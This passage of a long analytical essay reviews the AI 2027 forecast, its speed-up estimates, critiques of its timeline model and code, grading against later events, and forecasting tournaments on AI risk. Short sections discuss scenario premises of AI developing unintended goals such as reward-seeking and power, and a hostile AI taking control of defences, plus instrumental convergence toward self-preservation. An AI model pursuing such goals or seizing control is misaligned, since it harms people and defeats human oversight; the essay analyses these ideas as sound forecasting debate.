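| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less computing power | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that identical copies share | 0.8 to 1 |

Multiplying the (geometric) middles of these ranges gives the total:

2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8

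They settle on 5 and say plainly that it is "just a guess".

For the superhuman researcher, the same method gave a speed-up of 417, which the forecasters set aside because it "feels too high". Two other estimates came out at 26 and 24, so they chose 25. They call this agreement surprising, but both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for raising every researcher to the level of the best. That factor comes from asking eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The estimate of 24 otherwise depends mainly on five people from AI companies, whose answers ranged from 1.5 to 20. The forecasters got the two later speed-ups, 250 and 2,000, by extrapolating from the same small survey to abilities far beyond those of any human researcher.

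These numbers determine how quickly the story moves. Take the step from coder to researcher as four years of human work, and let the speed-up grow exponentially from 5 to 25 along the way:

calendar time = 4 × ln(25 ÷ 5) ÷ (25 − 5) ≈ 0.32 years

That is about four months, which matches the supplement's median. If the speed-up instead grew from 2 to 10, the step would take about ten months. The median estimates for the three steps are 4, 19 and 95 years of human work, which the supplement fits into 13 months.

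The forecast's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and even that is too narrow, because the simulation treats the speed-ups as known. The interval is a very weak check on the story's date of December 2027, since almost any date would have fallen inside it. FutureSearch's forecasters answered the same questions and expected the first step to take almost twice as long as the authors did, and the second about three times as long.

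Inference calls the scenario a "backwards rationalisation for how a singularity could happen". The authors did judge a method by its result when they threw out 417 for feeling wrong. But that choice made the scenario slower, which is not what people working backwards from an early superintelligence would do.

### Computing power, factories and money

Inference's reviewer disagrees mainly about experiments, arguing that AI companies already have more ideas than they can test. One source told the reviewer that a new design must succeed at 10 or 12 sizes before it goes into a major training run. OpenBrain has 200,000 superhuman coders and 5 million chips for experiments, or only 25 chips per coder. The reviewer would rather have 33,000 coders and 6 million chips, and expects superhuman coders to make research between 1.2 and 3 times as fast. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was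 progressing at twice its historical rate. If AI is the main cause, the bottom of the reviewer's range is hard to defend.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated part of this objection, that the work AI can't speed up limits the overall pace (Amdahl's law). They reply that AI with better judgement would choose more valuable experiments and so make more progress with the same number. The logic is sound, but a superhuman coder, as they define it, need not be better than people at choosing experiments. The reply therefore supports their case for the later speed-ups more than their case for the first.

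Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, also thinks the scenario neglects bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report on one of them, the limits on how much research can happen in parallel. These limits could delay an explosive acceleration even when AI does all the research.

Outside the data centre, the argument is an analogy. Alexander cites Willow Run, the American factory that was producing a bomber every hour three years after the government asked Ford to build it. The reasoning is that if officials in the 1940s could do that in three years, superintelligence could convert much of the economy in one. Alexander admits he is sceptical of this part.

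Inference also doubted that anyone would pay for all this, since it found the analysis behind the forecast of $100 billion a year in revenue by 2027 flimsy. Later revenue figures have undercut this objection. The scenario gave the leading company $55 billion a year in 2026, and by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, so the larger of them was earning at least $50 billion. FutureSearch, which was part of the project, had a related doubt. It suspected that a company with a profitable product might care more about selling it than about racing to AGI.

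### Rivals, goals and defences

Alexander justifies the race by comparing superintelligence to nuclear weapons. If the first country to have it can dominate all the others, the leader is tempted to use it at once and the follower to do something desperate. Inference replies that great powers fear upsetting the nuclear balance, so nobody in Washington would be "jubilant" at the prospect of overturning it, as the committee in the story is. Kokotajlo's tabletop exercises might offer some evidence of which behaviour is more likely. The MIRI reviewer urged him to publish statistics on how the exercises ended, which would be better evidence than one story based on them.

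The AI Futures Project devotes a supplement, *AI Goals Forecast*, to the premise about goals, and says that it "justifies that assumption". *AI Goals Forecast* considers several things an AI might come to want, including high scores on whatever its training rewards, proxies that merely correlated with reward during training, and things useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and power. The list shows that training could fail in many ways, but to predict failure, a forecaster also needs a probability that training works as intended. On AXRP, Lifland recalled giving the particular goal in the story a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%".

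Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, challenges a premise that has no supplement. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay about where they are, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer by 2029. Buterin estimates that cleaner air would cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of about 18. An AI that expected its attack to fail even partly might not attempt it.

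He concedes that this works only if the hostile AI doesn't already control the defences. In AI 2027 it largely does, because takeoff is so fast. Alexander expects freely available models to trail the leaders by a year or two, and the intelligence explosion takes about that long, so nobody else has AI of comparable strength when it matters. Anyone who doubts the speed-ups therefore also has grounds to doubt that people would be defenceless.

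### The conjunction problem

Suppose that each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. The chance that all six are true is 0.8^6, or about 26%. Adding four details with a 70% chance each, such as the theft of a model and the newspaper report, lowers the probability of the whole story to about 6%.

However, the longer story may seem more likely to a reader, because each detail supplies a cause for the next. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States and the Soviet Union would then break diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely a break was for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability, but the two estimates can't both be right, because a break for any reason includes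 a break that follows an invasion.

This is a reason not to believe the story as told, but a weaker reason to doubt its main claims. Early superintelligence needs only the first four premises, which in this example have a 41% chance of all being true, and it could also arrive by a route the story doesn't include.

The MIRI reviewer's separate complaint that AI 2027 is "unrealistically smooth" is a stronger objection to its dates. Suppose there are ten periods, each with a 20% chance of a war, a crash or a new law that causes a serious delay. The most likely outcome in each period is no delay, so a scenario that always follows the most likely next step will have none, although the chance of ten periods without a delay is only 0.8^10, or about 11%. Leaving out delays in this way is an example of the planning fallacy. Surprises can also speed things up, but the reviewer argues that they can't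 do so by nearly as much. The reviewer still agreed with most of the story, but expected it to look too fast in hindsight.

### Checking the story against events

The authors call their task "impossible" but compare it to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which can be useful even if no real war matches them. Their more specific reply to the conjunction problem is that a detailed path gives them something to check. If events are following roughly the same path at a different speed, the authors can measure that speed and rescale the remaining dates.

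They did this first in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, and found that measured quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the figure at 70–90%. These are some of the individual results:

| In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on a test of fixing real software bugs by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
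| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| Leading company earning $18 billion a year in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leader 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0–2 months |
| China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Chinese models about six months behind | About seven months |
| Leader secure against major criminal hackers and insiders by mid-2026 | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was |

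The authors' largest error was expecting AI to become much more prominent among the public's concerns. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no change, though they now think it was a poor measure. They also did badly on uplift, which scored 17%. One of them explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this score was so low mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

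Critics anticipated some of this. The MIRI reviewer objected to giving one company a clear lead and doubted that China would suddenly "wake up", and the authors now list both as misses.

Rescaling is simple arithmetic. The authors' figures imply that the story reaches Automated Coder about 20 months after publication. At 75% of the pace, that becomes 20 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 27 months, or mid-2027, and at 60% it becomes 33 months, or early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier on this basis.

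The estimated pace depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The figures differ because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. The February estimate that takeoff would start in late 2027 also relied on a constant pace. When the group allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the estimate moved to mid-2028.

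More importantly, the grades cover only the period before AI can do AI research. They are good evidence that the authors understood how AI would develop in 2025 and 2026, but most of the disputed premises concern what happens after that period. Uplift is the graded quantity closest to those premises, and the authors' predictions about it were among their worst.

### Other ways to build a scenario

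Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for AGI by 2027 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. The series is mainly an argument for its forecast, whereas AI 2027 is a story with supporting arguments. Aschenbrenner projected that computing power and better algorithms would contribute equally to an increase in effective compute of about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years, with further gains from turning chatbots into agents. There is evidence for these trends, but his estimate of how much progress AGI requires depends on an analogy. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, so another jump of that size should produce something like a researcher.

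Two years later, *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* left most of his large claims open, including AGI by 2027 and a government AI project by 2027 or 2028. It judged revenue to be well behind the figure of about $100 billion a year that he had sketched, but OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached that figure soon afterwards.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tried not to commit to one set of premises. It began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept nine, including whether AI makes AI research at least three times as fast, whether anyone solves alignment (making AI share its developer's goals), and whether the United States and China escalate their rivalry. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2^9, or 512, combinations. It then discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the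 rest into roughly ten scenarios.

This turns several premises of AI 2027 into open questions, which helps a government that has to prepare for more than one future. But CFG reintroduced assumptions when it chose which combinations to discard. It ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, which removes 128 of the 512 combinations. Yet Inference's reviewer, who is critical of the arms-race premise, thinks the mere belief that AI could be decisive might be enough to start an arms race. CFG also dropped futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, because the other futures matter more to policymakers and not because these are unlikely. The number of scenarios in which something happens therefore doesn't indicate how probable it is.

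The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026 and starts from a policy that the group recommends. The group has to show that the plan would work if governments adopted it, but not that they will adopt it. This makes the scenario's politics easier to defend, but the argument depends more on the model of AI progress, which has to predict what happens when a policy limits computing power. While working on that question, the group found that its model had let software improvements take effect without anyone training a new AI to use them. Lifland and colleagues added the missing training run, which made the model's takeoff somewhat slower.

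## What did criticism of the AI 2027 timeline model change?

In June 2025, two months after AI 2027 appeared, the computational physicist titotal published a critique of its timelines supplement, having read the forecasters' code as well as their text. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied first in a comment and then, in December, in a long post. The exchange is an unusually useful test of whether debate is productive, because Lifland and Kokotajlo recorded what they changed and how far each change moved the forecast date.

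### Two routes to a superhuman coder

Lifland and colleagues estimated in two ways when a superhuman coder would arrive. The first, time-horizon extension, starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and assumes the first doubling takes four and a half months. It projects when the horizon will reach the forecaster's threshold (ten years for Lifland, six weeks for Jurkovic), then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough. It then moves the date earlier to account for AI speeding up research along the way. Repeating the calculation many times with inputs drawn from the forecaster's ranges produces a distribution of dates.

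The second method, benchmarks and gaps, starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of research problems in machine learning. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human score, then extrapolated the time horizon from there to the point where AI could handle well-specified projects that take a person about a month. They then estimated the time needed to close each remaining gap between such projects and a real engineer's work, such as handling more complicated software. By titotal's count, the forecast allowed about 18 months for the time-horizon step and about 24 for the gaps.

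Most of the argument was about the first method, especially the shape of its curve. The forecasters gave a 45% chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a 45% chance to growth with a constant doubling time, and a 10% chance to growth that slows down.

### A curve with a deadline

Call the length of the first doubling T. The time taken by n doublings is:

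T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = T × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time can never exceed T ÷ 0.1, or ten times the length of the first doubling. If T is 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Counting from April 2025, the horizon passes every finite length by January 2029. The formula doesn't work for later dates, and titotal got a complex number when he entered 2030.

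This deadline doesn't depend on where the curve starts. The table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of ten working years from three starting points, before any allowance for AI speeding up research:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 26 | 117 months | 42 months |
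| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, an AI that starts with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the real one's, reaches the threshold only eight months later. When a Reddit user made this change in the forecasters' own code, the most likely date stayed in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The choice of threshold also makes little difference, since the curve rises from Jurkovic's threshold to Lifland's, which is 80 times higher, in less than eight months.

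In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland accepts the algebra but objects to changing only the starting horizon. If doublings get easier as AI gets more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon is earlier on the same curve, where each doubling takes longer. Under that assumption, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and the ten-year threshold would be more than 160 years away.

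That is a good answer to the charge of absurdity, but the deadline still depends on just two numbers, the current doubling time and the rate at which doublings shorten. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the deadline is 90 months away, and at 15% it is 30 months away. The April model used 10% in every superexponential run. Lifland's June update replaced this fixed rate with a range.

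### Why should doublings get shorter?

titotal thought the evidence for this curve was very thin. The supplement had offered four reasons:

- Companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, which points the other way, and Lifland withdrew the argument.
- The time horizon had been doubling faster since 2024. A one-off gain, or a new but steady pace, would explain that equally well.
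- People seem to find the step from one-month to two-month tasks easier than the step from one day to two. titotal doubted that this holds for AI, which learns from examples and has far more examples of short tasks.
- An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. The supplement itself hedged this claim so heavily that titotal didn't think its authors endorsed it.

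In December, Lifland agreed that his original reasoning had been underdeveloped. But after more thought, he decided that 45% had been too low.

His main argument was now the one about infinite horizons, which Kwa and colleagues had also made when they introduced the measure. Part of the dispute was about what a horizon is. Some people took it to measure how intrinsically difficult a task is, and on that view no AI could have an infinite horizon, since some tasks will always be too hard. Lifland meant it relative to people, so an AI has an infinite horizon if it can do whatever people can do, however long they take.

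Kokotajlo defended the idea with a toy model in the comments under the group's next model. Suppose AI starts a task with a head start over a person, because it knows more, but then makes slower progress. The person catches up after:

time to catch up = head start ÷ (person's rate − AI's rate)

If an AI starts 10 units ahead of a person who gains 2 units an hour, and the AI gains 1 unit an hour, it stays ahead for 10 hours. At 1.5 units an hour it stays ahead for 20 hours, at 1.9 for 100 hours, and at 2 the person never catches up. The horizon therefore goes from 10 hours to infinity when the AI's rate only doubles.

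In AI Futures Project's comment thread, a physicist objected that nobody spends more than about ten years of a career on pure software engineering, so an AI with a ten-year horizon could already be superhuman. He said its horizon could then keep growing exponentially, much as chess programs have kept improving since they overtook people. He also argued that progress on a task levels off over time, for both people and AI. Kokotajlo agreed about the levelling off but said it did not change the result.

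Lifland's argument shows that if AI comes to outperform people at tasks of every length, a constant doubling time must eventually fail, but it doesn't show when. The group concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before AI reaches that level. Lifland's belief that the acceleration starts earlier rests on a second argument, that long tasks depend mostly on planning and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over between long tasks better than specialised knowledge does.

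He estimated how much easier each doubling gets by judging how hard various jumps in horizon would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling is 7% easier than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied 30%. He settled on 8%, partly because 30% fitted past data badly. Not looking at the implications was a sensible precaution, but the estimate still comes from one programmer's sense of his own work.

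titotal had a further objection that the December reply didn't fully meet. With the original inputs, the curve goes from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. That is hardly enough time to gather data, install chips or train a new model, and the model already counts AI's help with research separately. Planning skills that carry over would make such a jump easier to learn, but the AI would still need time to learn it.

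### Errors in the code and the text

The most consequential mistake was in the formula for how much AI speeds up research. The forecasters put the speed-up at 1.1 in early 2025 and at 8.5 with a superhuman coder, and the code had to fill in the values between. Halfway, it took the geometric mean of the two:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had intended to average only the part above 1, since 1 means no help:

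1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

titotal found the problem by running the formula backwards. For earlier years it gave speed-ups below 1, as if researchers with AI had once worked more slowly than researchers without it. A commenter under the critique proposed splitting progress into a human part and an AI part and letting only the AI part grow, which is close to what Lifland had meant to do. Correcting the formula moved the median nine months later.

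The correction also made the superexponential curve fit METR's past results much better, though it made the constant-doubling curve fit the oldest ones worse. The group says the improvement was largely luck, because nobody had run the model backwards before publication. If they had, they would have found the bug.

titotal also found places where the text gave a misleading picture of the code. The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, with a ceiling that the forecasters had guessed, but the simulation never used the fitted curve. Each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand. The fit put the best human score between early 2026 and early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. AI Futures Project replied that the fit had informed these judgements, reworded the text, and agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point. titotal had made a mistake here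 too. He first wrote that the supplement left out these hand-entered dates, then found them in a table and apologised.

The best-known graph from AI 2027 had a similar problem. It showed a time horizon climbing steeply towards 2027, and Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo later posted new METR results against it as modest support for their forecast. But the model had not produced that curve, so anyone who judged the forecast by the graph was not judging the model's output. Lifland had drawn a simplified version in which each doubling was 15% easier than the last, instead of 10%, and he later discovered that a coding error had also changed its shape. The group apologised and added, probably correctly, that the model's actual central path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates when compared with that path.

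The two sides were closer on uncertainty. titotal objected that every run started with a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, despite wide error bars in METR's data, and that even the model's broad final distribution was too narrow. The group thought varying the starting horizon would make little difference, but partly accepted the second criticism, since its members also allow for uncertainty outside the model.

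### Other curves and missing obstacles

titotal's more general complaint was that METR's data, 11 points at the time, could not support a model with so many inputs. He fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each and got almost equally good matches to the past. By 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and stressed that he endorsed none of them:

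| Curve | Reaches six weeks | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The 2024–2025 pace continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth gradually speeds up, with no deadline | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

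Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

Later results have helped test some of these curves. In April 2026, the early Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, so far short of six weeks that it counts against the first two curves. METR's long-run trend gives about 50 minutes for that date, so it was too slow.

The same result is weak evidence about whether doublings are getting shorter. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, a constant doubling time of four and a half months gives 1.6 hours a year later. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the figure is 1.9 hours. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, and METR had also changed its tasks in the meantime. The two curves differ clearly only at horizons too long for METR to measure well, so forecasters have to choose between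 them largely by argument.

*Comments on AI 2027*, a post from April 2025, called the benchmarks-and-gaps method unreliable because people are bad at guessing what a job requires and have found new gaps whenever AI has closed the known ones. One of the forecasters replied that with earlier benchmarks it had been clearer that solving them would leave AI far from superhuman coding, but agreed that chess was a warning, since people once thought it would require general intelligence. The post also called it implausible that computing power and algorithms would both keep improving exponentially after 2028, even at half their previous rate.

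A commenter on the December reply thought AI would more likely than not need at least one more breakthrough before it could manage long projects by itself. Nobody knows how long a breakthrough will take, so adding one to the model would lower the probability of an early date and spread the remaining probability over many more years. The corrections to the code don't address this objection, because it is about the inference from the time horizon to the milestone.

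### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal did not offer a forecast of his own. He wanted a model to have either a strong theoretical justification or a good record against data before anyone based decisions on it, and he thought this one had neither. He recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

Lifland answered that people can't avoid relying on some timeline. Someone who goes to law school pays now and earns the money back over a career, so ignoring AI when deciding whether to go amounts to assuming that it will change little for decades. Appealing to "extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle the matter, because people would plan differently if they thought AGI was equally likely in each of the next thousand years than if they gave some weight to AI companies that expect it within two or three.

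He therefore defended publishing what he called the "least bad" model available, since the alternative was intuition alone. Publication let readers see where the dates came from and let critics find the mistakes. The group had offered to pay for useful criticism, and titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, both received $500.

*The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal by another blogger, took a position between the two. The blogger had once run the forecasters' code with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero, because the curve looked suspicious, and praised titotal's technical work. But titotal seemed far more confident in his philosophical conclusions than in anything he said about dates. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the process should work this way, with forecasters publishing a wrong answer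 at length, somebody correcting it in detail, and the model becoming less wrong.

This defence works if readers know the model is rough. A commenter under the critique said the inputs looked tuned to the forecasters' intuitions, so he would have been disappointed if he had taken the graphs for straightforward extrapolations. Lifland conceded that he had probably done some of this tuning unintentionally. He had hesitated to add a prominent warning because he feared readers would dismiss the forecast altogether, but the supplement now says that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

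### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Model replaced both of the old methods. It has three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The model extends METR's trend to an Automated Coder, allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's help with research, and for doublings that get easier or harder.
2. AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose experiments well and learn from them. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher.
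3. AI improves itself without human researchers. Progress accelerates if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

The revised model no longer includes the RE-Bench step. Its simulations now start in 2012, so anyone can compare the results with what actually happened, and a website lets readers change the inputs. These changes respond to specific criticisms from titotal.

The dates moved a long way. With Lifland's median inputs, the old time-horizon method put a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was not. The new model gave December 2031, which is between three and five years later. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows:

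| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the time horizon | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year |

New data account for little of this. Measured 80% horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's inputs implied, which added 0.6 years. The projections of slower growth in computing power and staff may also reflect events, but the group says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

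The contribution of critics is harder to isolate. One cause of the two-year item was the old model's assumption that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would also permanently improve twice as fast, even though improvements get harder to find. The group says it had not realised it was making this assumption. The other cause was that the old model gave AI too large a speed-up on the way to a superhuman coder. The bug that titotal found explains half of that excess, so it can account for at most one of the five years.

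The critics' effect was larger in a separate calculation. When the group corrected the old time-horizon method with every change titotal and Johnson had suggested, plus a few small ones of its own, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. This 27-month delay can't simply be subtracted from the five years, because the group rebuilt the model afterwards.

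Lifland's forecast needed less correction than his model did, because his overall median of 2030 already allowed for mistakes he had not found. In December he allowed less for such mistakes, because he thought the new model was less likely to contain simple bugs.

The rebuilt model still depends heavily on the assumption that titotal had attacked hardest, that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. This assumption explains the range from 2028 to 2049 that Kwa criticised in his METR post. The range is so wide partly because Lifland now required a horizon of about 125 years, which takes a long time to reach if the doubling time is constant. With Kokotajlo's inputs, a constant doubling time delayed the date by only five years, to 2034, and setting it to four months brought the date back to 2030. Kokotajlo told titotal in the comments that it was reasonable to combine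 a constant doubling time with a lower required horizon, and that the model allows this. The uplift and revenue methods that Lifland and colleagues added in 2026 depend less on the shape of the curve.

### Did the two sides converge?

In response to criticism of errors in the AI 2027 timeline model, the group behind it corrected the formula, replaced the graph, clarified the text and dropped a method. Few of these changes required either side to accept the other's view of AI, which may be why the group made them so easily. Lifland's first reply said that the criticisms would not significantly move the group's overall median, but he later crossed this out and wrote that they plausibly would.

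The two sides ended further apart on the shape of the curve. titotal had argued that superexponential growth deserved much less weight than the original model gave it, and Lifland concluded that it deserved more. Asked about the December model, titotal said he wasn't keen to go through it again and wanted to see it tested against real data. He thought METR's simple exponential had held up over the past year, unlike the superexponential prediction. METR's 2026 results then ran well ahead of its original seven-month doubling trend. Superexponential growth would explain that, but so would a faster exponential.

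It is impossible to say whether their dates converged, because titotal never gave one. The group's dates did move later, mainly because its members had found flaws in their own model rather than because they had come to share his doubts about forecasting.

The faulty model of April 2025 may turn out to be more accurate than the corrected one. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was back to November 2027. The Automated Coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, but if both arrive around then, the faulty model's date will have been closer. The bug would still have been a mistake, because the early date would have been right partly by overstating how much AI helps with research, while something else, such as faster growth in AI's abilities, made up for the missing help.

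## Do organised debates between forecasters reduce disagreement?

Organised debates make convergence easier to measure than it was in the exchange with titotal. The organisers pick people who disagree, record their forecasts before and after, and pay them for taking part. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP panel, has held two such debates relevant to AI. The first covered several threats to humanity, including nuclear war and pandemics, and the second focused on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. In both, the institute also asked participants to forecast some dates.

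### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, it had 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated again and submitted new forecasts. In the last stage, teams also saw the work of another team. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

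The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so for the long-term questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other participants will say. They also paid bonuses to people who did this well and wrote persuasive reasons. The scheme gives participants a reason to learn what others believe, but no reason to agree with them.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope behind the design, which was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce a consensus. These were the final medians on AI:

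| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| The same, by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed about other dangers too, but less. For extinction from any cause, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

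### What happened to the dates

After four months of discussion, the superforecasters' predicted date for advanced AI was still 14 years later than the AI experts'. "Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

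During the tournament, the superforecasters came to disagree less among themselves, while the AI experts came to disagree more. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%, and that of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%. On whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42% and the AI experts' tripled.

These results are weak evidence that debate reduces disagreement among superforecasters but increases it among experts. Only nine AI experts gave a date and only five answered the Bostrom question, so one person with an unusual view could have caused the whole increase. Drop-outs can also change a group's spread even if nobody changes their mind, and a commenter on the Institute's announcement cites drop-out rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts.

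The written arguments about timelines were familiar. Teams that expected AI sooner pointed to recent progress and the possibility that models would keep improving as they got larger. Teams that expected it later thought AI would need new breakthroughs or run short of training data, and noted how badly past AI forecasts had done. Both groups cited war, which might speed up AI by starting an arms race or delay it by interrupting research.

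A survey after the tournament suggests another reason why debate did little to reduce disagreement. Many participants did not have one settled view. The median expert gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 10% chance that this would happen before 2100. Any year before 2070 is also before 2100, so the second probability can't be lower. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% and 3%.

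Hadshar also put some of the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's Biological Anchors model. The model gave a 35% chance that the training run for transformative AI would be affordable by 2070, about nine times the probability the superforecasters gave directly for explosive growth by that year. Affordable training and explosive growth are different events, and the superforecasters never endorsed the rest of Cotra's model. Still, a debate could lead people to agree on the price of computing without reducing their disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive.

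### Why did so few people change their minds?

In comments on the announcement, several participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by the time they came. He also said he felt no connection to a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. A third suspected that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness".

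Scott Alexander thought many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Such unfamiliarity is plausible even among the experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation.

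One explanation, which the organisers suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the question is too far in the future for anyone to prove them wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

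Making ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 is weak evidence of bias, because someone who honestly expects the danger to come from AI much more capable than today's would do the same. Overestimating other people's worry is stronger evidence, because it is a plain error that the participants had a financial incentive to avoid.

The superforecasters made errors too. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

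Researchers could now test whether this embarrassing feedback, which was missing in 2022, changes minds that argument did not. The Institute's review scored the forecasts but did not test this. In LEAP's 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did, whereas in the tournament they expected it later. However, LEAP has different participants and a different definition of AGI, so this doesn't show that the tournament's superforecasters changed their minds.

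### Eight weeks on one question

The Institute ran its second debate in April and May 2023, partly to find out whether better engagement would reduce disagreement. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The results appeared in March 2024.

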